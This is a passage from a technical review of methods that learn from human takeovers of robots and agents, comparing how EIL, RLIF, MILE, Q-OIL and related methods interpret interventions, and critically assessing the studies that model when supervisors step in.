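|---|---|---|
| Correction against plan, point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Correction against plan, whole path | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| Value falls until the takeover | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Value rises, then falls | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

Comparing neighbouring steps gave better goal inference than comparing all pairs. Wang and Fitzgerald take this to suggest that the timing of a takeover is better evidence of local changes than of a complete ranking of all earlier steps.

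Wang and Fitzgerald then combined the point-by-point pairs with the falling-value pairs, learning a separate value function from each. The combination had the lowest divergence in goal inference and came second in forecasting, behind the falling-value pairs alone. In both tests it did significantly better than an adaptation of MILE, a model of when supervisors step in. They conclude that when people correct and how they correct provide complementary information.

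The evidence for that is weaker than it appears, because the combination was not significantly better than the falling-value pairs on either test. Those pairs use only the steps before the takeover, not what the person did afterward. In this data, the earlier steps, which HG-DAgger discards, were enough to do about as well as both sources together. This fits the pilot study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, in which takeovers followed stalled progress.

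To check whether the values depended on particular people, the researchers repeated the tests with participants whose corrections were not in the training data. The combination did not get significantly worse at goal inference or forecasting. The adaptation of MILE got worse at goal inference, and the point-by-point pairs got worse at forecasting. The new participants had supervised the same robot in the same experiment, so this is evidence that the values transfer to new people, but it doesn't show whether they transfer to new tasks.

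Two features of the design limit what the scores can show about the preferences themselves. Training used the true goals as targets and adjusted *V* until the assumed pattern of preferences fitted the true goal better than the alternatives. Good goal inference therefore shows that the pairs contain information about the goal, but it does not confirm that people's opinion of the robot really fell at every step. The forecasts also covered only runs that ended in a takeover, so the network had to predict when the person would step in, but not whether they would. A robot would need to predict both to avoid takeovers.

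Wang and Fitzgerald also did not use the learned values to train a policy. Work on PPL and PVP has shown that an agent can act better after learning from both the human's action and its own. It is not yet known whether an agent would also act better after learning from the decline before the takeover.

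## Cases in which the three readings disagree

At the cart's corner, all three readings are right. Going straight was unacceptable, it led to a takeover, and turning hard left was better. But the readings make different claims, so one can be true of a takeover while another is false, and the choice of reading matters in those cases.

| Reading | Agent's action | Human's action | Actions nobody tried |
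|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability bound | Its value gap exceeds the takeover threshold | No claim | No claim |
| Takeover penalty | It leads to a takeover | No claim | No claim |
| Implied preference | It is worse than the human's action | It is better than the agent's action | No claim |

A method that ranks the untried actions has to add an assumption. EIL's correction loss, for example, treats all of them as worse than the human's action.

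The bound implies the preference if the human's action was itself acceptable. With a threshold of 0.5, the human's action has a gap of at most 0.5 and the agent's has a larger one, so the human's must be better. If the human's action was unacceptable, the preference doesn't follow, because the human may have replaced the agent's action with a worse one.

The preference doesn't imply the bound either, since gentle left is better than hard left and both are acceptable. The bound would follow only if the human's action were better by more than the threshold. Hard left is better than going straight by 0.6, which is enough, but a log of preferences doesn't include the size of the difference.

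The penalty depends on what the supervisor will do, so it doesn't directly measure how good the action is. Penalized actions are the same as unacceptable ones only if the supervisor takes over for every unacceptable action and for no other reason. A penalty also doesn't imply a preference, because it doesn't depend on what the human did. Supervisors let many slightly inferior actions pass, so the human's action can be preferred without the agent's being penalized.

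### A sound objection and a worse correction

Suppose the supervisor rightly rejects going straight but panics and brakes, which is even worse. The bound is still true, but the preference for braking over going straight is false. The penalty correctly lowers the value of going straight, and RLIF doesn't imitate the braking. EIL also correctly rejects going straight, but its correction loss pushes the cost of braking below that of every other action.

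A preference learner can improve slightly before it gets worse. The policy from the previous section goes straight with probability 0.7 and chooses each other action with probability 0.1. The average value of its actions is 0.33. One training step on "braking over straight" raises the average to 0.36, because some of the probability that going straight loses passes to the two left turns. A second step on the same pair brings the average back to 0.33, and further steps lower it as the policy brakes more often.

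Human corrections can be poor when a robot has many joints and is hard to steer. *ROVE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots, therefore treats corrections as a mixture of good and bad.

### How often the human's action was better

The pilot study by Teegavarapu and colleagues gives a rough measure of how often the preference is false. Its eight participants, all familiar with operating robots remotely, supervised three simulated pick-and-place and assembly tasks. The log covers about 2,000 runs and 200,000 steps, and the humans controlled about 40,000 of those steps.

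To grade the actions, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task with a reward only for success, and used its estimated action values *Q*<sup>*</sup>. Since the discount factor γ is below 1, each extra step before success lowers the value:

$$Q^*(s,a) \propto \gamma^{\,n(s,a)}$$

Here *n*(*s*, *a*) is the number of steps to success if the robot takes action *a* and the reference policy does the rest, so a "better" action is one that leads to success sooner. By this measure, the human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. A method that stored every correction as a preference would have got 30% to 48% of the pairs wrong.

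Whole corrections were often unhelpful too. The researchers divided the number of steps a correction saved by the number it took. For example, if a 10-step correction moves the robot from 50 steps away from success to 44, the score is 0.6. The score was below 1 for 83% of corrections and negative for 30.1%, meaning the robot ended up further from success than when the human took over.

These figures are good evidence that a single correction can be a poor guide to what the robot should do. They are weaker evidence about what people prefer, because the measure depends only on how quickly one policy would finish the task. A person who backs the gripper away to try a new approach seems to lose ground at first, even if the new approach works. The estimated values also contain errors. In a deterministic simulation with exact values, no correction could save more steps than it takes, yet 17% of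 the scores were 1 or higher. Random errors of this kind pull the share of better actions towards 50%, so the true share may be higher than the study found.

Takeovers were linked to stalled progress for every participant and task. But the participants took over when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they had been told to do this, the finding partly reflects their instructions.

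### A state that was already lost

The bound is false when the speeding cart chooses gentle left, the least bad action at the corner, and the supervisor takes over anyway. Gentle left has a value gap of 0 there, so the supervisor is objecting to the situation rather than the action.

If an agent speeds and the supervisor then takes over and steers hard left, a preference learner stores a false preference pair. Penalizing the takeover works best here because the penalty also lowers the value of speeding, which was the real mistake.

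The penalty is misplaced when the agent did nothing to cause the state that led to the takeover. If someone has parked a trolley across the corridor, every action there ends in a takeover, and the cart may learn to avoid a corridor that is usually clear. Web agents, which carry out tasks in a browser, run into similar obstacles. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports on recordings of 20 people working with such an agent on 400 tasks. Some took over because the agent could not handle a drop-down menu or a captcha, a test that websites use to keep programs out. An agent penalized for such takeovers might avoid pages with captchas even when the task requires those pages.

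A late takeover makes a lost state more likely. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed data from 120 people who supervised a robot arm, many of whom waited until the end of the movement to take over. A model that used several features of the movement predicted the takeovers better than one that used only its efficiency, and the researchers concluded that the decision to take over depends on the path so far as well as the current state. The comparison doesn't test that conclusion directly, since both models had access to the whole path. If that conclusion is correct, a takeover could be an accurate judgement of the path but a false one of the last action.

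### A harmless difference in style

Another supervisor might value a hard left at 1.0 and a gentle left at 0.9. When the cart turns gently left, this supervisor takes over to make the hard left they always make. The preference is true, but the bound is false because the gap is only 0.1. EIL labels a good turn as unacceptable.

The penalty correctly predicts what this supervisor will do. But if the cart also earns a task reward, the penalty can still make it give up some of that reward to avoid a harmless turn. Avoiding gentle turns may not even reduce the number of takeovers if other supervisors prefer them.

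Guo and colleagues found that people often left preferences out of their instructions, such as which brand of toothpaste to buy, and only noticed the omission when the agent acted against those preferences. In these cases, the agent had followed its instructions. In others, it overlooked a stated requirement, such as a price limit. A log could show the human replacing one product with another in both kinds of case, but the agent's behaviour was unacceptable only in the second.

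In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, the fully trained robots and the humans also seemed to differ in style. Both succeeded in about 70% to 80% of attempts, but they appeared to use different methods, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. Imitating the humans' corrections can then do harm even if each correction is sound. A policy that has practised grasping from the left and copies grasps from the right could settle on a movement between the two and miss the object.

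### A misjudged agent

The supervisor may also be wrong about what the agent is about to do. If they steer hard left because they didn't realise the cart was about to turn gently left, the bound and the preference are both false. RLIF penalises the last step the cart executed, which was an ordinary approach to the corner. The cart may then learn to avoid approaches that alarm its supervisor. That is useful if the supervisor stays alarmed by them, but wasteful if they would soon have learned to trust the cart.

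*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people make this mistake. Sixty participants each supervised a robot arm as it placed 64 coloured shapes into matching holes. The researchers had planned every movement in advance, so they knew whether the robot would have succeeded without help. Half the participants had a competent robot, which would have succeeded in 75% of trials, and half had a weak one, which would have succeeded in 25%. The arm moved directly to its goal, exaggerated its path to show early where it was heading ("readable" motion), or moved misleadingly.

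| Measure | Weak robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that participants did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that participants interrupted | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Path left at takeover, direct motion | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| Path left at takeover, readable motion | 4.4% | 16.1% |

People took over from the competent robot earlier than from the weak one, and more often when they didn't need to. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the competent robot and let its mistakes pass. They suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and react to the first sign of trouble, but give a weak robot the benefit of the doubt.

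At these average rates, a participant with the competent robot took over about 20 times, and about 5 of those takeovers interrupted a run that would have succeeded. With the weak robot, fewer than 1 in 100 takeovers interrupted such a run. The rate of needless takeovers varied widely between participants, so a few people may account for many of them. Some participants may also have taken over because they disliked the robot's path, not because they misjudged its goal, which would make those takeovers cases of style.

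The results support the objection that human feedback depends on how well the agent usually performs. Participants were more likely to take over in response to the same movement when the robot usually did well. But they had been told that the robot was learning from them, so they may have acted more like teachers than ordinary supervisors would.

Readable motion had no significant effect on either kind of error, but with only ten people for each combination of competence and motion, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. People who pushed harder tended to make more precise corrections, and with the weak robot this link was weaker when the motion was readable than when it was direct. The tests of timing and effort treated every trial as independent, although each person contributed many, so they probably overstate how certain those results are.

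Feedback from a robot may matter more than the shape of its movements. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) examined shared control, in which a robot guesses what a person wants and helps them do it. When the robot gave people feedback, its guesses were right more often and changed less often, with no significant difference between forms of feedback. The study is indirect evidence about takeovers because it counted changes in the robot's guess, not the person's objections.

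### A stop that offers no alternative

An emergency stop is enough to apply the bound or the penalty, but it gives a preference learner no pair of actions to learn from unless the designer treats halting as the preferred action, as Larian and colleagues do. Treating it that way is reasonable if the stop is taken as evidence of danger ahead. But a policy that learned it as a ranking of actions would brake at the corner, which the supervisor ranks as the worst action.

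Stops can also mislead the other learners. In the study by Guo and colleagues, some participants who had already had to repeat a task because of earlier errors stopped the web agent before it made a mistake, particularly one they could not undo. Suppose a user stops an agent that has just opened the correct payment page because they are worried about what it might do next. The bound and the penalty would both count opening the page against the agent.

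### Corrections as soft guidance

Q-OIL, the learning method that Teegavarapu and colleagues built on their findings, treats a correction as a suggestion worth trying. The agent earns an ordinary task reward *r* and a small bonus *b* for each step under human control. Two networks estimate action values, and training moves them towards these targets:

$$\begin{aligned}
Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) &\leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')\\
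Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) &\leftarrow r + b\,h + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')
\end{aligned}$$

The marker *h* is 1 if the human chose the action and 0 otherwise, and *a*′ is the policy's action in the next state *s*′. The policy favours actions with a high *Q*<sub>opt</sub>. It also imitates the corrections, but with a weight of only about 0.1.

Suppose *b* is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and the cart has not yet earned any task reward. If the supervisor takes over and brakes, braking gets an optimistic value of 0.1 and the cart becomes more likely to try it. Later the cart turns left and reaches its destination five steps after the turn, for a reward of 1. The left turn is then worth about 0.59, well above the 0.1 for braking. The bad correction wastes some time, but a task reward can override it, whereas a stored preference for braking would remain in the data.

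Q-OIL's second network keeps the bonus from spreading to earlier steps, which nothing in PVP prevents. With a single network, the step that brought the cart to the corner would gain 0.09 from the bonus, so speeding into a takeover would look attractive. In Q-OIL, the value of that step depends on *Q*<sub>task</sub>, which contains no bonus.

The researchers argue that the bonus fades by itself as takeovers become rarer, but this is true only of actions that the agent goes on to repeat. After one hard left by the human and nine by the cart, the average bonus for that turn is *b*/10. An action that only the human ever took keeps its full bonus, however rare takeovers become. The damage should be limited because the bonus is small, 0.025 in most of the experiments.

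Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs in total. Q-OIL had the highest success rate and needed the fewest takeovers, while RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn in the time available. On a real robot arm with one supervisor and three tasks, the researchers report success rates 10% to 50% higher than the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort.

A test with a two-armed robot says more about the bonus, because the comparison method was the same except that *b* was 0.

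| Task | Success with bonus | Success without | Human control with bonus | Human control without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack pocket | 50% | 0% | 18.1% | 25.2% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 70% | 30% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

The success rates come from 30 trials of the first task and 10 of the second. The researchers seem to have trained each method only once per task, so some of the difference could be luck.

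In simulations with programmed supervisors, soft guidance was most useful when the supervisors were least skilled, which is where Q-OIL had its largest lead. When the supervisor's corrections always led to success, most methods learned quickly, and HG-DAgger was competitive. Unlike RLIF, however, Q-OIL needs a task reward, so someone still has to define success.

### User edits as three kinds of feedback

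People who correct a language model's draft leave a similar record. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) uses past edits to write a description of what the user likes, which guides later drafts. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues train the model itself and point out that one edit provides three kinds of feedback. The edited text is a demonstration to imitate, it is preferable to the original draft, and the amount of editing is a penalty to reduce. This resembles a takeover penalty, except that it grows with the size of the correction.

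They prove results about when each use works. Suppose a user turns any draft into the ideal text with a probability of at least μ. Then edited texts are closer to the ideal than the drafts were:

$$\left\|\pi_{\text{edited}}-\pi^*\right\| \le (1-\mu)\left\|\pi_{\text{draft}}-\pi^*\right\|$$

Each π is a distribution over texts, π<sup>*</sup> is the ideal one, and the bars measure the distance between two distributions. A model that imitates the edits perfectly keeps at most a fifth of the original distance if μ is 0.8, but may keep nine tenths if μ is 0.1. Learning from preferences avoids this limit, because an edit can be an improvement without being ideal, but it needs data that covers the kinds of text the model might write. Learning from cost works well when the cost function is simple and the original drafts include some good ones.

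The proof for preferences assumes that users favour better text. Specifically, the odds of a user editing draft A into draft B, rather than B into A, must match how much more likely B is than A under the ideal distribution. This assumption fails when a supervisor panics and brakes.

Misra and colleagues tested the methods on summaries and emails, with a second language model playing the user. A thorough user edited the draft to satisfy all of their preferences, and a partial user satisfied only some. The table shows how much editing new drafts needed on average, relative to their length, so lower is better. The columns show which user supplied the training data, and all the tests used the thorough user.

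| Method | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, partial | Emails, thorough | Emails, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on edits | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and preference together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation was much less useful for summaries when the training edits were partial, as the theory predicts. When the edits were thorough, learning from preferences alone made summaries worse than no training, perhaps because these models tended to repeat themselves. Combining imitation with preference learning produced far better summaries than either method alone. PPL showed the same pattern in driving.

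The method in the last row tries the three trained models during use and increasingly relies on whichever needs the least editing. It wasn't the best in any column, but its largest shortfall from the best method was about 0.16, as small as the combined loss's and far smaller than the 0.87 for preferences alone. A designer who doesn't know which reading fits a particular user could therefore use that user's later corrections to choose one.

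Misra and colleagues did not test a model trained on the cost, so their experiments don't show how a penalty would have compared. The simulated users edited only to satisfy preferences they really had, and never misjudged a draft or made it worse by accident. The experiments therefore don't cover the conditions in which a preference inferred from an edit is most likely to be false.

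## Models of when a supervisor steps in

Each of the three readings depends on an assumption about what leads a supervisor to take over. A *takeover model* states that assumption as the probability of a takeover in each situation. Researchers need such models to write programs that stand in for human supervisors in simulation. A learning method can also use a takeover model in reverse, to estimate from a takeover what the supervisor thought of the agent.

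### A fixed threshold

In the simplest model, the supervisor takes over whenever the value gap exceeds the takeover threshold θ, and never otherwise:

$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \text{gap}(s,a)>\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With θ = 0.5, the cart's supervisor always takes over when the cart goes straight or brakes at the corner, and never when it turns left. The takeovers separate the four actions into two groups but do not rank the actions within each group.

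The programmed supervisor in the driving simulation of Spencer and colleagues followed a slightly different rule. It had its own hand-tuned cost function, took over when the cost of the car's planned path exceeded a threshold *B*<sub>E</sub>, and handed back control once the cost dropped below it. This rule depends on how bad the action is, not on how much worse it is than the alternatives, so the supervisor can also take over when every available action is bad.

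Spencer and colleagues used this program to test how strict a supervisor should be. They tried five values of *B*<sub>E</sub> from −1 to 1 and compared the learners after 200 steps. A learner's error was how much higher its actions scored than the supervisor's own on the supervisor's cost function.

Learning was slower when the supervisor was either very strict or very lax. A very strict supervisor does most of the driving, so the learner makes few mistakes and rarely reaches the varied states it would learn most from. If the threshold were even lower, the supervisor would always be in control and training would amount to behavioural cloning. A very lax supervisor almost never steps in, so the learner gets hardly any corrections, and EIL labels nearly everything it does as acceptable.

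The best setting was in between, but its value applies only to this simulation because the range from −1 to 1 depends on the units of one hand-made cost function. Spencer and colleagues also acknowledge that human supervisors could not set their threshold so precisely.

### A supervisor who makes mistakes

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF with a programmed supervisor that sometimes misses a bad action or interrupts a good one:

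$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s,a)=\begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a_{\text{exp}})>Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a)+\delta\\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *a*<sub>exp</sub> is the action the supervisor would take if in control, and *Q*<sub>ref</sub> is the value of an action under a reference policy, which may perform better than the supervisor can. Luo and colleagues suggest a β close to 1, such as 0.95.

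The rule compares the agent's action with the supervisor's own action, which may not be the best one. Suppose δ is 0.5 and the cart goes straight. A supervisor who would steer hard left sees an improvement of 0.6 and takes over with 95% probability. A supervisor who would only panic and brake sees a loss of 0.1 and takes over with 5% probability, even though going straight is equally wrong in both cases. In this model, supervisors with good judgement but poor control tend to stay out of situations they would make worse, but real people who panic probably don't foresee that they will.

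Using a single β for both kinds of mistake is convenient but not very realistic. At ten steps a second, a 5% chance of interrupting an acceptable action means a needless takeover about every two seconds. The probability of a takeover also jumps at δ and is flat on either side, so a takeover is no stronger evidence of a huge gap than of one just above δ. Luo and colleagues concede that the model may not represent real people well, and say they also tested RLIF with a human operator for this reason.

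### What the supervisor expects: MILE

A person watching a robot usually has to decide whether to step in before seeing its next action. *MILE* (model-based intervention learning; Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) therefore compares the supervisor's action with what the supervisor *expects* the robot to do. In the paper's example, a robot moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a kitchen counter. A supervisor who expects it to hit the jar will probably step in, but is less likely to do so if the jar is plastic, because less is at stake.

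Their formula is a *probit model*, in which the probability rises smoothly with the expected improvement:

$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s,a_{\text{h}})=\Phi\left(\frac{Q(s,a_{\text{h}})-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}\left[Q(s,a')\right]-c}{\sigma}\right)$$

Φ is again the cumulative normal curve, and *a*<sub>h</sub> is the action the human would take. The *mental model* π̂ gives the probability the supervisor assigns to each robot action. The threshold *c* represents the effort of taking over, and σ is the amount of noise in the decision.

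Suppose *c* is 0.5, σ is 0.2 and the cart's supervisor would steer hard left, which is worth 0.8. If the supervisor is certain that the cart will go straight, the expected improvement is 0.6 and they take over with 69% probability. If they think the cart has a 70% chance of going straight and a 10% chance of taking each other action, the expected value of its action is 0.33, so the expected improvement falls to 0.47 and the probability of a takeover to 44%.

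The formula does not include the action the cart is actually about to take, so a cart about to turn gently left is as likely to be taken over as one about to go straight. Under this model, a takeover is evidence about the agent's usual behaviour as the supervisor understands it, not directly about the action it interrupted.

### Learning with the model

MILE has to learn without knowing the supervisor's values. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the human chooses better actions more often, according to the *Boltzmann* rule:

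$$\pi_{\text{h}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')}$$

Taking logarithms and subtracting removes the denominator:

$$\ln\pi_{\text{h}}(a\mid s)-\ln\pi_{\text{h}}(a'\mid s)=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')$$

Differences in log-probability can therefore replace differences in value throughout the takeover formula. One neural network learns the human's policy, which the robot will later use, and another learns the mental model. Training minimises

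$$J=\lambda J_{\text{when}}+(1-\lambda)J_{\text{what}}$$

*J*<sub>when</sub> penalises wrong predictions about whether the human is in control at each step. The method makes these predictions by averaging the takeover probability over the actions the human might choose. *J*<sub>what</sub> is an ordinary imitation loss on the corrections. The weight λ was 0.5.

Silence affects the policy through *J*<sub>when</sub>. If the learned policy implies that the human had a much better action available than the one they expected from the robot, the model predicts a takeover, so a silent step counts against that policy. Unlike EIL, this method uses silence without labelling every silent step as approved. But training can also account for the silence by changing the mental model, as if the supervisor had expected a better action from the robot. In the real-robot experiments, the researchers limited this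 by showing people three runs of the initial policy and initializing the mental model from the same runs.

### How well MILE performed

In simulation, Korkmaz and Bıyık tried MILE on a lunar lander and three robot-arm tasks. The arm tasks used 15 supervised runs each, with the supervisor in control less than 30% of the time. MILE did best or tied for best on all four tasks. The method of Mandlekar and colleagues, a similar method called Sirius, and HG-DAgger tied with it on the lander, and RLIF tied with it on peg insertion. When training continued one run at a time on two of the arm tasks, MILE matched its supervisor's success rate within 10 runs and then surpassed it.

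The other methods normally start with demonstrations, which MILE does not need. When given demonstrations for a drawer-opening task, the imitation methods became competitive but levelled off near the supervisor's own success rate. With five demonstrations, RLIF still did worse than MILE.

In all these simulations, the supervisor was a program that used MILE's own formula to decide when to take over. The results therefore show that the method learns efficiently when its model of the supervisor is right, but they are not evidence that people behave as the model assumes.

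In a test of MILE on a physical robot, a person supervised an arm that had to put an octagonal block through a closely fitting hole. The starting policy had learned from 120 demonstrations and could not complete the task. After four rounds of three runs each, MILE succeeded in 80% of attempts, while the imitation methods made little progress.

Korkmaz and Bıyık then asked 10 people, aged 20 to 28, to supervise the same task. Each supervised five runs in one experiment and five rounds of two runs in another, with no instructions about how often to step in. They intervened in 30% to 40% of steps, so always predicting "no takeover" would be right 60% to 70% of the time. MILE's predictions were more accurate than this baseline and than those of a neural network trained on the earlier rounds.

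That is encouraging, but the neural network was trained on at most eight runs and had no built-in model of how supervisors decide. A share of 30% to 40% must also include steps in the middle of corrections, so the accuracy reflects how long people keep control as well as when they take it.

Data from real traffic give some support to the idea that supervisors compare an agent's behaviour with their own. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) fits a model to how drivers brake after taking over from an assisted-driving system, then applies it to the approach before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when *looming*, the rate at which the vehicle ahead grows in their view, exceeded what the model predicted. But the model improved only slightly on a flexible statistical model, and other models of how drivers follow a vehicle did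 about as well. The study does not claim to identify what any driver expected.

### Errors that add up

MILE judges each moment separately. Korkmaz and Bıyık list this as a limitation, since people may wait to see whether a robot gets into real trouble. The rule behind the cost comparisons of Zhu and colleagues lets errors accumulate instead. If *c*(*s*, *a*) is the supervisor's private cost for a step, the supervisor takes over when

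$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t}c(s_i,a_i)>\theta$$

Suppose *w* is 30, as in the study, θ is 0.5, and the cart drifts towards a wall at a cost of 0.02 per step. No single step would trigger a takeover, but the total cost would pass 0.5 at step 26. One large error with a cost of 0.6 would trigger a takeover at once. If the drift cost only 0.01 per step, the total within the window would never exceed 0.31, and the supervisor would let the cart drift indefinitely.

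Treating distraction as a higher threshold for stepping in is a rough approximation, because a distracted supervisor who looks up late may object to errors that a tolerant one would accept. Zhu and colleagues saw that their experts sometimes failed to react in time and sometimes noticed a mistake but waited to see whether the car would recover.

Teegavarapu and colleagues built their finding about stalled progress into a similar model:

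$$P(\text{takeover})=\begin{cases}p_{\text{stalled}} & \text{if } V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})<d\\ p_{\text{moving}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*V*<sup>*</sup>(*s*) is the value of a state if the robot acts well from there on, and *d* is the minimum progress over *k* steps that the supervisor considers enough. The researchers took the two probabilities from the takeover rates in their data and searched for the best values of *d* and *k*, with *k* between 1 and 32 steps.

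Stalled progress and accumulated error are closely related. Suppose the value of a state is minus the number of steps still needed, and every action has a certain outcome. The best action then brings the robot one step closer to success, and the gap of any other action is the number of steps it wastes. Over *k* steps,

$$V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-k})=k-\sum_{i=t-k}^{t-1}\text{gap}(s_i,a_i)$$

If the cart was 20 steps from its destination ten steps ago and is now 17 steps away, it has made 3 steps of progress and wasted 7. In this case, too little progress is the same as too much accumulated error. The two correspond less exactly in the study itself, where the values are discounted, but both models use a stretch of behaviour instead of the last action.

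Teegavarapu and colleagues tested how well three models predicted takeovers in their human data. In the table, precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of real takeovers that the model predicted.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Progress over recent steps | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Value of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

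Recent progress was the better predictor, but still a poor one, since more than four in five of the takeovers it predicted did not happen. The comparison may also favour the progress model, because Teegavarapu and colleagues describe both the data used to tune it and the data used in this test as held out. If those are the same data, the model's scores are too high.

The choice of supervisor model can change which learning method looks best. The researchers ranked the six methods by final success in their test with four human supervisors, then repeated the ranking with programmed supervisors. The progress model reproduced the human ranking exactly. The ranking favoured HG-DAgger when the program judged single actions, and HIL-SERL when takeovers were random. Six methods is a small sample, but the result is a reason for caution about the simulated comparisons for RLIF and MILE, whose supervisors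 judged one moment at a time.

### Thresholds that depend on the state

The same steering error may be harmless in a wide hall and serious beside a wall. A supervisor who cares only about safety might apply a threshold only in a set *D* of dangerous states:

$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s\in D \text{ and } \text{gap}(s,a)>\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The lack of a takeover outside *D* then gives no information about the agent's action. The cart could take a wasteful route across an empty hall every day without the supervisor ever taking over, and a method that counts this as approval would rate the route as acceptable.

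Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, describe a robot that learns from a few human takeovers when to ask for help. They do not confine takeovers to dangerous states. Their programmed supervisor takes over whenever its action and the agent's differ by more than a fixed amount:

$$\lVert a_{\text{agent}}-a_{\text{h}}\rVert^2>\epsilon$$

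Under this rule, a harmless difference counts as much as a dangerous one of the same size. The researchers consider danger only when they evaluate the agent, by separately counting its deviations in states that make the expert brake suddenly or turn sharply. They also give an example in which a person takes over from a novice agent when the car ahead swerves, but trusts a proficient agent to handle a curve. A threshold may therefore depend on the agent's record as well as the state.

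Taking over also has a price, which MILE represents by a fixed *c*. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) lets the price vary with the state *x*. A necessary condition for an override in its model reduces to

$$p\ge\frac{h(x)}{h(x)+a(x)}$$

Here *p* is the human's propensity to override, *h* is the human's cost of switching control, and *a* is the corresponding cost for the autonomous system. If the costs are equal, *p* must be at least 0.5. If the human's cost is a third of the system's, 0.25 is enough. A supervisor may therefore let an action pass that they would correct if taking over were less tiring.

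### How much evidence a takeover provides

A threshold model makes it possible to say how strongly a takeover counts against an action. Suppose the probability of a takeover is

$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s,a)=\Phi\left(\frac{\text{gap}(s,a)-\theta}{0.2}\right)$$

and the learner wants to know whether the agent's action was as bad as going straight at the corner, with a gap of 0.8, or as harmless as a hard left, with a gap of 0.2. A supervisor with a threshold of 0.5 takes over from straight 93% of the time and from hard left 7% of the time. Dividing one by the other, a takeover favours the larger gap by 14 to 1. The ratio depends heavily on the threshold.

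| Threshold | Takeovers from straight | Takeovers from hard left | A takeover favours straight by | Silence favours hard left by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 69% | 1.4 to 1 | 1,300 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 93% | 7% | 14 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| 0.85 | 40% | 0.06% | 700 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |

A strict supervisor takes over after most actions, so a takeover gives the learner little evidence about the action before it, while the rare decision not to take over gives a lot. The reverse is true of a tolerant supervisor.

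The learner multiplies its prior odds by these ratios. Suppose its prior probability that such an action is as bad as going straight is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A takeover at a threshold of 0.5 raises the odds to 14 to 9, or a probability of 61%. At a threshold of 0.1, the probability rises only to 14%. In both cases, EIL would put the action in the bad set and RLIF would give it a penalty of −1.

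The figure of 1,300 to 1 also holds only if the strict supervisor never looks away. If the supervisor looks away 1% of the time, whatever the agent is doing, silence favours hard left by only about 31 to 1, and at 20% the ratio falls to 2.2 to 1. The ratios for takeovers do not change, because looking away makes a takeover from either action less likely by the same proportion. Strong conclusions from silence therefore require much better evidence that the supervisor was watching than strong conclusions from takeovers do.

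Repeated takeovers strengthen the evidence only if the supervisor's errors are independent. Two independent takeovers at a threshold of 0.5 favour straight by about 195 to 1, but a supervisor who always misjudges the same corner gives the learner the same mistake twice. Spencer and colleagues tested an inconsistent supervisor in a racing game. The supervisor was a trained neural network that often gave very different scores to states that looked alike, so it labelled some bad states good and some good states bad. EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first but then plateaued, which the researchers attribute to the inconsistency.

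### What takeovers alone cannot identify

The calculation above takes the gaps, the threshold and the noise as given, but a log contains none of them. At best, we can use many repetitions to estimate how often each action leads to a takeover. In the probit model, that rate determines only the combination (gap − θ)/σ, which is 1.5 for going straight and −1.5 for a hard left. The following explanations all predict takeover rates of 93% for going straight and 7% for a hard left.

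| Gap of straight | Gap of hard left | Threshold | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.1 |

The explanation with gaps of 8 and 2 only changes the units, while the others differ in substance. If the gap of hard left is 0, hard left is the best action available and the supervisor is stricter than the cart's usual one. If the noise is 0.1, going straight is a smaller mistake and the supervisor is more consistent.

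More varied behaviour by the agent can rule out some explanations. With the original values, the supervisor takes over only 0.6% of the time when the cart tries a gentle left. If hard left were the best action, that rate would be at least 7%. But the cart has to try gentle left often enough to show the difference, and more trials cannot determine the units.

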